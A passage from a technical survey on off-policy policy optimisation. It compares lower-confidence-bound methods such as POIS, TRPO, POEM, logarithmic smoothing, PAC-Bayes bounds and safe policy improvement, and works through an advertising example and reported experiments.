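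One repair is to cap the weights, as in the bounds of Thomas and colleagues. Another is *defensive importance sampling*, which *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) uses to avoid assuming that the weights have bounded variance. It draws a fraction α of the data from the target policy and the rest from the behaviour policy, then computes each weight relative to the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/α, so neither can d2. With α = 0.1, d2 is at most 10. The method suits algorithms that can collect fresh data as they learn, but someone with only old records cannot use it.

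### POIS: collect, optimise, collect again

POIS applies the bound repeatedly. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories. It then adjusts the policy's parameters by many small steps, each of which increases

V̂ − λ √(d2/n), with λ = M √((1 − δ)/δ),

using only the recorded batch. When the objective stops improving, the algorithm adopts the new policy, collects another batch with it and starts again. At that point the new policy is the behaviour policy, so d2 returns to 1 and the search can move away from the new starting point. A sequence of cautious rounds can therefore travel a long way.

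Simpler policy-gradient methods discard each batch after a single step, because the data no longer come from the current policy. POIS takes several steps on the same batch and stops when a further step would increase the penalty more than it increases the estimated performance.

The algorithm has two versions. The action-based version randomises each action, and its importance weight is a product of ratios over the whole trajectory. Its exact d2 depends on how the environment responds to actions, which is unknown, and a simple worst-case substitute grows exponentially with the length of the task. Metelli and colleagues therefore estimate d2 from the recorded trajectories. This makes the search practical, but the objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

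The parameter-based version randomises once per trajectory. It draws the policy's parameters from a normal distribution and then acts deterministically, so the weight is a ratio of two known densities. Its d2 has an exact formula that depends on the number of parameters but not on the length of the task. If the mean of each of 1,000 independent parameters shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, d2 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

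Metelli and colleagues tested both versions on standard simulated control problems. On Cartpole, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, they varied δ in the action-based version, using simple linear policies and averaging over 20 runs. Performance was best at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.2 the effective sample size stayed large, but the policy changed so slowly that it never reached the best performance. With δ close to 1 the penalty almost vanished, the weights became erratic and performance was worse than at 0.4.

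Learning was fastest at δ = 0.4, which corresponds to only 60% confidence and a margin of 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.4 at δ = 0.05. This setting would give a weak guarantee even if the objective were an exact bound. Metelli and colleagues say that the best δ depends on the task and may change during learning. Although δ has a clear statistical meaning, it worked as a tuning parameter in these experiments.

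They also compared POIS with two leading methods, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both versions of POIS did significantly better than either method on Cartpole with linear policies, but worse on the Inverted Pendulum task. The researchers attribute the worse result to weighting each trajectory as a whole, which means a good action gets no credit if its trajectory went badly.

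With three-layer neural networks, the action-based version came close to TRPO but had a lower average on all four tasks. It scored 4,843 against 4,870 at balancing a pole, and 88.7 against 96.0 at making a simulated robot swim. These averages come from five runs each, and the pole-balancing difference is within the margin of error. The parameter-based version was weaker, and it needed two approximations to work because the exact d2 was too sensitive to small changes in thousands of network parameters. One approximation replaced d2/n with an estimate based on the recorded weights.

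The experiments show that penalising uncertainty can match strong methods that limit each step in other ways, but not that it produces better policies overall.

### Bounds for a different error

TRPO is also derived from a lower bound, but its penalty accounts for a different kind of error. In a task with several decisions, a new policy changes both the actions and the situations, called *states*, that arise later. For example, a new dosing rule may bring patients into conditions that the old rule rarely produced.

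Let A(s,a) be the *advantage* of action a in state s. It is how much more total reward the old policy would earn by taking a first and then carrying on as usual, compared with its own average from that state. The expected return of a new policy π is then exactly

V(π) = V(old) + Σₛ ρ_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a),

where ρ_π(s) counts how often π visits state s, with later visits counting for less. A visit t steps ahead counts γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

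The difficulty is ρ_π, because nobody has run π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked instead with a substitute, L(π), that uses the old policy's visits. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, finds the policy π′ with the highest L and then mixes it with the old one, following π′ with probability α at each decision. In a slightly simplified form, the bound is

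V(new) ≥ L(new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state.

The penalty is proportional to α² because the substitute goes wrong only when the two policies differ more than once in a trajectory. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives an exact identity for finite sequences that makes this visible. With two decisions, whose importance weights are w₁ and w₂, and a total reward R,

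V(π) − V(old) = E[R(w₁w₂ − 1)] = E[R((w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1))] + E[R(w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1)].

The first term on the right is the substitute, which treats the two changes separately, and the second is its error. If each weight differs from 1 by 1%, the product of the two differences is 0.01%. All of these terms are true averages under the old policy, the values that infinitely many records would give, so they contain no sampling error.

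*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound from mixtures to arbitrary policies. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and α becomes the largest such distance in any state. The 2 in the penalty becomes 4, and ε becomes the largest absolute advantage of any single action. The bound equals the true return when the two policies are the same, so the policy with the highest bound is at least as good as the old one, provided that the advantages are known exactly.

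The bound also allows the policy to change very little. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600εα², while the largest possible gain in L is 200εα. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.5%, which means changing at most one decision in 200 in any state.

### From a penalty to a fixed limit

Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty coefficient from the theory made the steps too small to be useful, and that a smaller one was hard to choose reliably. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, explains that no single coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one problem as learning changes the policy. TRPO therefore maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, another measure of the difference between two distributions. It averages this divergence over states, although the theory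 uses the state where the policies differ most. In the 2015 experiments on simulated robots, TRPO learned to hop and walk with a limit of 0.01. An otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient produced no forward movement on either task.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a limit on how much a step of this kind can reduce performance. At ordinary settings, the limit is too loose to rule anything out. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ε, where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any state. But the loss can never exceed 100 times ε, because the discounted visits add up to 100. The theory therefore inspired TRPO but does not guarantee its good results, which were found by experiment.

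For small steps, the KL divergence is half of d2 − 1, so TRPO and POIS measure distance in nearly the same way. A KL limit of 0.01 corresponds to a d2 of about 1.02 per decision. This fits the measurements in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), where TRPO and PPO both kept an effective sample size of about 97% of each batch. A competing method whose effective sample size fell to about 87% scored 81% higher than PPO on a simulated walking task and 47% higher on a four-legged one. Staying very close to the data is evidently not always best for learning, at least when fresh data are easy to collect.

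The two approaches differ in what determines the size of the step. In the advertising example, a KL limit of 0.01 would raise B's share from 0.10 to about 0.148 whether there were ten records, 1,000 or a million.

The theoretical penalty behind TRPO helps even less in that example. Each visitor involves a single decision, so there are no later states to change, γ is zero and the penalty disappears. The bound would support showing B to everybody whether the data came from 100 visitors or two. Metelli and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that this kind of bound contains only exact quantities. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out errors in estimating the advantages, but add that Kakade and Langford did consider such errors and that the same arguments would apply in their own setting.

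The Cantelli bound's weights cover whole trajectories, so they already correct for changes in later states. Its margin protects against sampling error, such as a high estimate that rests on a few lucky records, and it shrinks to zero with unlimited data. The penalty in conservative policy iteration and TRPO would remain, because it covers the error in the substitute objective L caused by changes in state visits, and more records from the old policy do not remove that error.

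### Combining the two penalties

Practical algorithms for long tasks often use the substitute objective and estimate it from limited data, so they are subject to both errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020) derived a bound with a penalty for each. The first is the usual penalty for changes in how often the policy visits each state. The second accounts for noise in the estimated gradient, the direction in which the policy should change. This second penalty is larger in directions where the estimate is noisier, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. Near the old policy, the combined bound holds with a chosen probability, apart from small approximation errors.

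Tests of the resulting algorithm, UA-TRPO, on four simulated robots used only 1,000 steps of experience per update, sometimes a single trajectory. TRPO experiments commonly use 5,000 to 50,000. With so little data, almost 40% of the updates proposed by ordinary TRPO had a KL divergence at least twice the intended size, and almost 20% at least three times. A later check in TRPO catches such updates, but the data used to compute them are largely wasted. UA-TRPO's updates were close to the intended size.

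Over 50 runs per robot, UA-TRPO's average performance was significantly better than TRPO's on the hopping robot and about the same on the other three. The worst fifth of its runs generally did as well as TRPO's worst fifth or better. When the researchers added noise that opposed the estimated gradient, UA-TRPO's average was 98% higher than TRPO's on one robot and 66% higher on another.

The experiments used a much smaller sampling penalty than the theorem requires. The required penalty depends on the number of parameters, about 5,000 here, so 1,000 samples are far too few to make it small. The researchers multiplied it by 0.0006, chosen so that the average step matched TRPO's. The results support penalising noisy directions more heavily, but they do not test the guarantee.

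*GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also states both kinds of bound, for robots that learn from experience collected by older versions of the policy. PPO ignores many of these records because its clipping removes a record's influence once the probability ratio has moved too far in the favoured direction. GIPO instead multiplies each ratio ρ by exp(−(ln ρ)²/(2σ²)), which smoothly reduces the influence of extreme ratios. The product cannot exceed exp(σ²/2), or 1.65 when σ = 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for sampling error. A separate lower bound accounts for the change in how often the policy visits each state and for the bias that the damping introduces.

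On ten simulated manipulation tasks with old data, GIPO with σ = 1 had an average normalised score of 0.73, compared with 0.18 for PPO. Lu and colleagues maximise the damped estimate rather than the lower bound itself, and rely on the damping to discourage large changes. They also warn that a policy whose measured gain is smaller than the sampling margin may not be an improvement.

Another line of work keeps the POIS bound but changes the weights. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton* (2022) replaces the product of ratios along a trajectory with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a state and take an action there. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, Del Col and Restelli, 2022) uses the matching variance bound, with d2 computed from those visit frequencies. A single ratio corrects for changed state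 visits without multiplying many factors, but it requires estimating the visit frequencies of a policy that nobody has run.

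## How can the bound be maximised over a large class of policies?

The guarantee behind a lower confidence bound holds only for a policy chosen before looking at the records. A search for the policy with the highest bound breaks this condition because it uses the records to choose. Each candidate's bound has some chance of exceeding the candidate's true expected return, and the search tends to select candidates for which it does, so the optimiser's curse affects bounds as well as estimates.

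The error can be large. For the policy that treated each of the 1,000 visitors separately and had an estimated click rate of 110%, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 82%, but the policy's true click rate would be about 55%. The variance of its weighted returns is 5.35, slightly less than the 5.65 for showing B to everybody, so a variance penalty can't prevent this error. The bound must also account for the number of policies the search could have returned.

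### Counting the candidates

The simplest allowance divides the error probability δ equally among the m candidate policies, so each bound has an error probability of δ/m. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of the m bounds is too high is then at most m · δ/m = δ, so the bound is valid for whichever policy the search picks.

Choosing among m policies widens the margin only a little when the list is short, because the margin depends on m only through a logarithm. In the example of the two advertisements, Hoeffding's margin for policies with weights of up to 10 is 0.39 for one policy, 0.55 for twenty and 0.92 for a million. But classes of policies are often far larger than a million. If a policy may respond to ten yes-or-no facts about the visitor, it can distinguish 1,024 kinds of visitor, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of assigning one of two advertisements to each kind. The margin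 is then 6.0, which is useless for a click rate because a click rate cannot exceed 1.

A class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many policies, so a plain union bound over them gives no useful guarantee. But many of those policies are nearly identical on any set of records. A *covering number* is the number of representative policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to at least one of them. A union bound over the representatives, with a small allowance for the difference between each policy and its nearest representative, then holds for the whole class.

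Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, combined this idea with the empirical Bernstein inequality. They work with losses instead of rewards, so they need an upper bound on the expected loss L(π), which is the mirror image of a lower bound on the expected return. Let ℓᵢ be the loss in record i, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, and let c be a cap on the importance weights. Write uᵢ = ℓᵢ · min(wᵢ, c) for the capped weighted loss, ū for its average and V for its sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

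L(π) ≤ ū + √(18VQ/n) + 15cQ/(n − 1), where Q = ln(10N/δ).

The covering number N is the number of representatives needed to match every policy's capped weighted losses to within c/n on each record, for the set of 2n records that requires the most representatives.

The constants make the bound very loose, even for the simplest continuous class, the policies that show B with some probability q. With a cap of 10 and 1,000 records, 500 values of q spaced 0.002 apart are enough to cover this class, so Q is about 11.5. The margin for the policy that shows B to everybody is then 2.8, about ten times the 0.29 that the empirical Bernstein inequality gives for one policy fixed in advance.

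### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims kept the form of the bound and dropped its constants. N is the same for every policy in the class, so it affects only the size of the penalty and not the way the penalty varies between policies. Their principle, *counterfactual risk minimisation*, is to choose the policy that minimises

ū + λ √(V/n),

where λ ≥ 0 is a setting to tune on held-out records. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary capped estimate. Because λ comes from tuning and not from the theorem, the minimum is not a guaranteed bound on the loss of the chosen policy.

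Adding a constant to every loss can change which policy is chosen, although it makes no difference in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose the losses are positive, such as the number of mistakes. A policy that gives zero probability to every recorded action has a weight of zero on every record, so its estimated loss and variance are both zero. These are the best possible values, but the policy gets them only because the records contain no information about it.

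The remedy is to subtract the largest possible loss and divide by the range:

ℓ′ = (ℓ − ℓ_max) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min).

The best outcome is now −1 and the worst is 0. For a task with six possible mistakes, making two of them gives a loss of −0.67. A policy that avoids all the records still has an estimate of 0, but that is now the worst score. Capping also keeps the estimate conservative, because it moves a negative loss towards 0.

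The same degenerate policy can be selected if λ is too large. Its penalty is zero, so it is selected whenever the penalty raises every other policy's objective above zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore suggest keeping λ small enough that the behaviour policy's objective stays negative. In the advertising example, λ would have to be below about 32. The cap also can't be too small, because all policies have the same estimate if it applies to every weight.

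### The POEM algorithm

POEM, short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models, applies the principle to policies of the form

π(a|x) = exp(θ · φ(x,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ · φ(x,a′)),

where φ(x,a) is a list of numbers describing the situation and action, and θ is a list of adjustable parameters. This is the *softmax* form, in which a higher score θ · φ makes an action more likely.

The average loss is a sum over records, so a computer can reduce it using a few records at a time. The standard deviation is not such a sum. POEM replaces it with an upper limit that is. Let V₀ and ū₀ be the values at the start of a pass through the data. The curve of a square root lies below its tangent, which gives the first inequality below, and a similar argument gives the second:

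√V ≤ √V₀/2 + V/(2√V₀) and −ū² ≤ ū₀² − 2ū₀ū.

V equals (Σuᵢ² − nū²)/(n − 1), so substituting the second inequality into the first leaves only sums of uᵢ and uᵢ². POEM updates θ with small batches of records and recomputes V₀ and ū₀ after each pass. The objective can have several local optima, and POEM may stop at any of them.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four data sets in which each example can have several labels. They trained a behaviour policy on 5% of the examples, used it to predict labels for the training set four times, and recorded only the number of wrong labels in each prediction. The table gives the average number of wrong labels on new examples over ten runs. They trained the full-information model on the correct labels, which they withheld from the other methods.

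| Data set (number of labels) | Behaviour policy | No variance penalty | POEM | Full-information model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast (14) | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC (22) | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL (4) | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM did significantly better than the version without the penalty on all four datasets, but the size of the benefit varied. On Scene, capped weights alone closed 40% of the gap between the behaviour policy and the full-information model, and adding the variance penalty raised this to 42%. On TMC, the penalty raised the share from 28% to 55%. These figures come from an optimiser that processed all the records at once. With small batches, the penalty made a large difference on Scene too, reducing the loss from 1.519 to 1.143. The penalty may therefore work partly by helping the optimiser.

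Another test made the behaviour policy less random by multiplying its parameters by factors of up to 32. As long as some randomness remained, POEM found a better policy, usually by a wider margin when there was more randomness. Once the multiplier reached 16, POEM only reproduced the behaviour policy's most likely choices. This failure is harmless, and the scaling of the losses helps to explain it. When the records show only one action for each situation, every other action is scored as if it led to the worst possible outcome, so copying the recorded action scores best.

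Faury and colleagues gave the variance penalty another interpretation. They considered all the ways to reweight the records within a chi-square divergence ε of equal weighting. For small ε, the highest average loss under any of these reweightings is exactly ū + √(εV), so minimising the POEM objective minimises the worst-case loss over many slightly different data sets. They also tried limiting the reweighting by KL divergence, which gives more influence to records with high weighted losses, and this version outperformed POEM on four benchmark data sets.

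### Logarithmic smoothing

The methods above start from one way of limiting large weights and then derive a bound for it. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) instead proved bounds for a broad family of estimators and then looked for the estimator with the tightest bound.

A short argument leads to their result. Let Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ be the weighted return of record i, with rewards between 0 and 1 and expected value V(π). Choose a smoothing parameter λ > 0 in advance (a different quantity from the λ in POEM). The average of 1 + λX is 1 + λV(π), so the product of the n ratios

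(1 + λXᵢ) / (1 + λV(π))

has an average of 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + λV) ≤ λV, gives

V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term on the right is the *logarithmic smoothing* estimate. The product is closely related to the imaginary capital in the betting bounds, and like those bounds this one doesn't require the largest possible weight. For showing B to everybody, with λ = 1/√n, it gives 0.43, the same as the betting bound.

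Sakhi and colleagues reached the formula through a series, which also explains where clipping comes from. For small λX,

(1/λ) ln(1 + λX) = X − λX²/2 + λ²X³/3 − …

Stopping after two terms also gives a valid bound, which penalises squared returns. Unlike the full logarithm, X − λX²/2 starts to fall once X passes 1/λ, so a larger return would lower the bound. Capping X at 1/λ prevents this, and the paper proves that no other adjustment makes the two-term bound tighter.

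The next table shows how much a single click contributes when λ = 0.1 and the cap is therefore 10.

| Weight of the click | Capped value | Capped value after the squared penalty | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 46.2 |

A weight of 1,000 counts for far less than 1,000, but it still counts for more than a weight of 100. Both bounds subtract the same amount for δ, so comparing the last two columns shows why the logarithmic bound is tighter.

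That subtracted amount, ln(1/δ)/(λn), doesn't depend on the policy. A union bound over m policies changes it to ln(m/δ)/(λn), which is also the same for every policy, so for a given λ one can choose a policy by maximising the smoothed estimate. The estimate is cautious because its logarithm makes a few very large weighted returns count for less than many moderate ones with the same total. With the 1,000 advertising records and λ = 1/√n, the estimate is highest when about 68% of visitors see B, whereas the Cantelli bound is highest at 17%.

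The paper also limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best policy on the list, π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

λ E[X*²/(1 + λX*)] + 2 ln(2m/δ)/(λn),

where X* is the weighted return under π*. The behaviour policy has to cover the best policy well, but it doesn't have to cover the others. A badly covered policy may have an estimate that is much too low, but it is unlikely to have one that is much too high.

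Sakhi and colleagues first compared how tight the bounds are. On one classification task recast as a decision problem, the relative gap between the logarithmic bound and the true value was 36% with 256 records and 3.5% with 16,384. The gaps were 92% and 13.8% for the empirical Bernstein bound for capped weights, and 37% and 4.1% for a bound for *implicit exploration*, which adds a small constant to the behaviour policy's probabilities. The earlier implicit exploration bound therefore already gave most of the improvement over POEM's bound, although the logarithmic bound is provably never looser than it.

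They then tested selection on 11 data sets, with ten random repetitions of each. The four candidates were a faulty behaviour policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the records. Choosing by the plain or self-normalised estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the behaviour policy, but choosing by a lower bound never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. The test had only four candidates, so the optimiser's curse could have little effect.

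### Charging for distance from a prior

A union bound can divide δ unequally among the policies. If policy j receives a share pⱼ, with the shares fixed beforehand and adding up to 1, then ln(1/δ) in its margin becomes ln(1/δ) + ln(1/pⱼ). Policies that look plausible in advance can be given larger shares, which makes their margins narrower than those of implausible policies.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to infinite classes. They treat a randomised policy as a probability distribution Q over fixed rules. For each visitor, the engine draws a rule from Q and takes the action it prescribes. Every randomised policy can be described this way. The user chooses a reference distribution P, called the *prior*, before seeing the records. The margin then contains KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, in place of ln(1/pⱼ). The two are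 equal when Q puts all its probability on rule j.

For a fixed rule, each record either matches the rule's action or contributes nothing. Averaging the logarithms over Q therefore takes the policy's probability outside the logarithm, and the bound of Sakhi and colleagues becomes

V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/λ] ln(1 + λrᵢ/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every Q at once, so a search may use the same records to choose Q and to compute its bound.

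The advertising example has two fixed rules, "always A" and "always B", and a policy that shows B with probability q gives them probabilities of 1 − q and q. If the prior is the behaviour policy, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and λ is again 1/√n, then showing B to everybody has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a lower bound of 0.35. The bound for the same policy chosen in advance was 0.43, so searching over all values of q lowers the bound by only about 0.07. The covering-number bound had a margin of 2.8.

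The highest bound is 0.401, at q = 0.22. The bound favours policies close to the behaviour policy because of the choice of prior. With a prior that gives the two rules equal probability, the bound peaks at 0.415, at q = 0.72. Both bounds are valid if the user chose the prior without looking at the rewards. The behaviour policy is a natural choice of prior because it existed before the data and usually does better than random actions, but the theory doesn't require it.

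London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, introduced this approach to learning from logged decisions. Their policies have the softmax form, with parameters drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the behaviour policy's parameters θ₀. If there are d parameters, and the two distributions have variances σ² and σ₀² with σ² ≤ σ₀², then

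KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ₀²) + (d/2) ln(σ₀²/σ²).

The first term leads to a simple method, which maximises the estimated reward minus λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The usual penalty in machine learning, λ‖θ‖², pulls the parameters towards zero and the policy towards uniformly random actions. London and Sandler replaced zero with θ₀, so a strong penalty returns the behaviour policy instead.

The experiments tested the method on two sets of images, with a behaviour policy trained on 1,000 labelled examples. The reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average reward on new images.

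| Method | Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Penalty towards zero | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Penalty towards the behaviour policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Same penalty, simpler objective | 0.798 | 0.614 |

The simpler objective replaces each action's probability with its logarithm, which leaves a single optimum. On Fashion-MNIST, the last three methods did not differ significantly. On CIFAR-100, POEM and the penalty towards zero both did worse than the behaviour policy, even though the strength of their penalties had been tuned on held-out records. So an objective modelled on a confidence bound can still produce a policy worse than the behaviour policy when its constants are tuned.

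The penalty towards the behaviour policy did worse than the ordinary penalty when the behaviour policy was worse than random, although London and Sandler think few organisations would run such a policy. If nobody recorded θ₀, a model fitted to the logged actions can replace it, and this gave nearly the same results. Their theorem is more useful as a guide than as a certificate. It limits the estimate by treating behaviour probabilities below a threshold τ as τ, and the margin grows in proportion to 1/τ when the second of its two terms dominates. The term (d/2) ln(σ₀²/σ²) can also dominate when there are many parameters.

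Sakhi and colleagues maximised their PAC-Bayes bound directly, without tuning a penalty. Across 200 combinations of data set, behaviour policy and random repetition, the bound certified on average 26% of the possible improvement over the behaviour policy, and the learned policies achieved 37%. The implicit-exploration bound, which is looser, certified less improvement but led to policies that were about as good.

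### Does the treatment of the weights matter?

These papers usually change two things together: how the estimator limits large weights and what penalty the search subtracts. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, separated the two by proving one PAC-Bayes bound for many kinds of estimator. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the estimated and the true return is at most

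√(K₁/(2n)) + B + K₂/(λn) + (λ/2)S.

K₁ and K₂ are the KL divergence from the prior plus logarithmic terms. B is an upper bound on the bias from shrinking the weights, and S measures their average squared size. The behaviour policy's probabilities are known, so every term is computable. The bound limits errors in both directions.

Part of the motivation was that a cap can discard too much of a large weight. Aouali's example has 100 actions, with reward probabilities that fall steadily from 0.1 for the first to 0.001 for the last. The behaviour policy takes action 50 with probability 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the others. Each of the other actions has a weight of 1,980, and a cap of 100 reduces it by a factor of about 20. The best action then has an expected estimate of 0.005, compared with 0.051 for action 50, so the search returns action 50 even with 50,000 records. But those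 records include only about 25 trials of each of the other actions, which is too few to identify the best one reliably.

Aouali's alternative, *exponential smoothing*, divides π(a|x) by μ(a|x)^α, with α between 0 and 1. This shrinks large weights but preserves the differences between rare actions. In the first experiments, it clearly outperformed earlier PAC-Bayes methods that cap the weights, except when the behaviour policy was close to random.

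Later experiments suggested that the choice of penalty mattered more than the choice of weights. When all the bounds used capped weights, the new bound still did better than the earlier ones designed for capping. Aouali also kept the objective fixed and varied the weights. Capping, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing gave similar results, and only the smooth formula of Metelli and colleagues did noticeably worse.

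The best results in that comparison came from a heuristic based on the bound, with separate penalties for bias, variance and distance from the behaviour policy, each with a coefficient set by hand. Aouali suggests that the exact bound did worse because its averages had to be estimated by random sampling. That version also recalculated the best λ from the data, although the theorem requires a λ fixed in advance. The two-sided bound is also loose because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although estimators that shrink the weights are less likely to make large overestimates. Logarithmic smoothing, which Aouali helped to develop after the original work on exponential smoothing, uses this difference.

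### Updating the policy batch by batch

Companies usually run the policy they have learned, record what happens and train again on everything collected so far. Later behaviour policies then depend on earlier data, which breaks the assumption that all the records are independent.

Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extended the PAC-Bayes bound to this setting. They weight each record by the probability that its own behaviour policy gave to the action, and they use Ville's inequality, as the betting bounds do, to make the guarantee hold after every batch at once. After k + 1 batches of m records each, the amount subtracted is

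[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (λ(k + 1)m).

The algorithm maximises this bound using all the data collected so far, runs the resulting policy to collect another m records, and repeats. The prior is always the original policy, so the penalty for moving away from it shrinks as records accumulate.

The method's shortfall from the best policy shrinks at a proven rate of 1/√((k + 1)m), no faster than with a single large batch, because the logarithm slightly distorts the rewards even when the behaviour policy is already optimal. Haddouche and Sakhi therefore adjusted the formula to estimate the difference between the new policy and the average of the policies that collected the data. If the new policy and the policies that collected the data are all the same, and that policy never randomises, the estimated difference is exactly zero.

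The adjusted method has a shortfall proportional to 1/(√m (k + 1)^α), where α can be any number below 1, so additional rounds help more than before. This result requires the best action to stand out from the others in at least some share of situations. Every policy along the way must also give the best action some minimum probability in every situation. The constant of proportionality grows without limit as α approaches 1.

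In one experiment they kept the total number of records fixed, started from a uniformly random policy and varied the number of batches. On CIFAR-100, where noise capped the average reward at 0.8, the basic method got an average reward of 0.197 with one batch, 0.406 with ten and 0.508 with a hundred. The adjusted method got 0.207, 0.455 and 0.558. Collecting data with improved policies therefore raised the reward much more than the adjustment did. On MNIST, which has only ten classes, the basic method improved from 0.674 with one batch to 0.782 with ten, but using a hundred batches didn't improve it further.

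Haddouche and Sakhi also compared their methods with an earlier sequential version of counterfactual risk minimisation, which improved more slowly and was especially cautious in the early rounds. That method trains only on the latest batch and doubles the batch size each time, while theirs reuse all the records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the variance penalty with logarithmic smoothing.

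## When does a high lower bound amount to a safe improvement?

A search for the highest lower bound always returns some policy, even when the evidence is weak. With 1,000 records of the two advertisements, the highest Cantelli bound was 0.375, well below the behaviour policy's recorded performance of 0.51, so this bound did not show that switching was safe.

*Safe policy improvement* adds a comparison with a *baseline*, the policy or performance level that the new policy must not fall below. A method achieves it if

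P(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is a loss that the user is willing to accept. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, because of this slack, a policy can meet the condition without being an improvement. In the advertising example, ζ = 0.01 would permit a loss of one click per hundred visitors. Even with ζ = 0, a method can satisfy the condition by always returning the baseline, so it also matters how often a method finds something better.

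### Bounding the difference

A simple test is whether the new policy's lower bound exceeds the baseline's estimated click rate. A strict test also accounts for error in the baseline estimate by requiring the new policy's lower bound to exceed an upper bound for the baseline, each with an error probability of δ/2. Both margins then count against the new policy, even though the two estimates come from the same visitors and share much of their noise.

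If the baseline is the behaviour policy, a single bound on the difference avoids this. Every record has a weight of 1 under the behaviour policy, so the estimated difference is

Δ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)Rᵢ.

The average of (w − 1)² is d2 − 1, so at δ = 0.05 Cantelli's inequality gives

V(π) − V(behaviour) ≥ Δ̂ − M √(19(d2 − 1)/n).

The margin is zero when the two policies agree, as it should be, because we know without data that an unchanged policy will perform as before.

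For a policy that shows B with probability q > 0.1, the estimated difference is 0.1(q − 0.1) and √(d2 − 1) is (q − 0.1)/0.3. The lower bound is therefore

(q − 0.1) · [0.1 − √(19/n)/0.3],

which is positive only if n exceeds about 21,100. With fewer records, the best choice is to keep the behaviour policy exactly as it is. With more, it is to show B to everybody. Unlike the margin on the return itself, this one grows in proportion to the step, so a small change needs as much evidence as a large one.

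Because w − 1 averages zero, subtracting a constant β from every reward leaves the expected value of Δ̂ unchanged. With β = ½, the adjusted rewards lie between −½ and ½, which halves M and reduces the number of records needed by a further factor of four. The table shows how many records each test needs at 95% confidence if the two click rates stay at 0.50 and 0.60.

| Test | Showing B to everybody | Showing B to 20% of visitors |
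|---|---|---|
| Separate Cantelli bounds for the two policies | 83,400 | 1.6 million |
| Cantelli bound for the new policy, treating 0.51 as exact | 23,500 | 211,000 |
| Cantelli bound on the difference | 21,100 | 21,100 |
| The same, with ½ subtracted from each reward | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| t-test on the difference | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| The same, with the best constant subtracted | 725 | 725 |

The last two rows use a normal approximation, so they are not strict guarantees, but they show how much of the 21,100 comes from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. Bounding the difference helps most when the change in policy is modest, because the two policies' estimates then share most of their noise.

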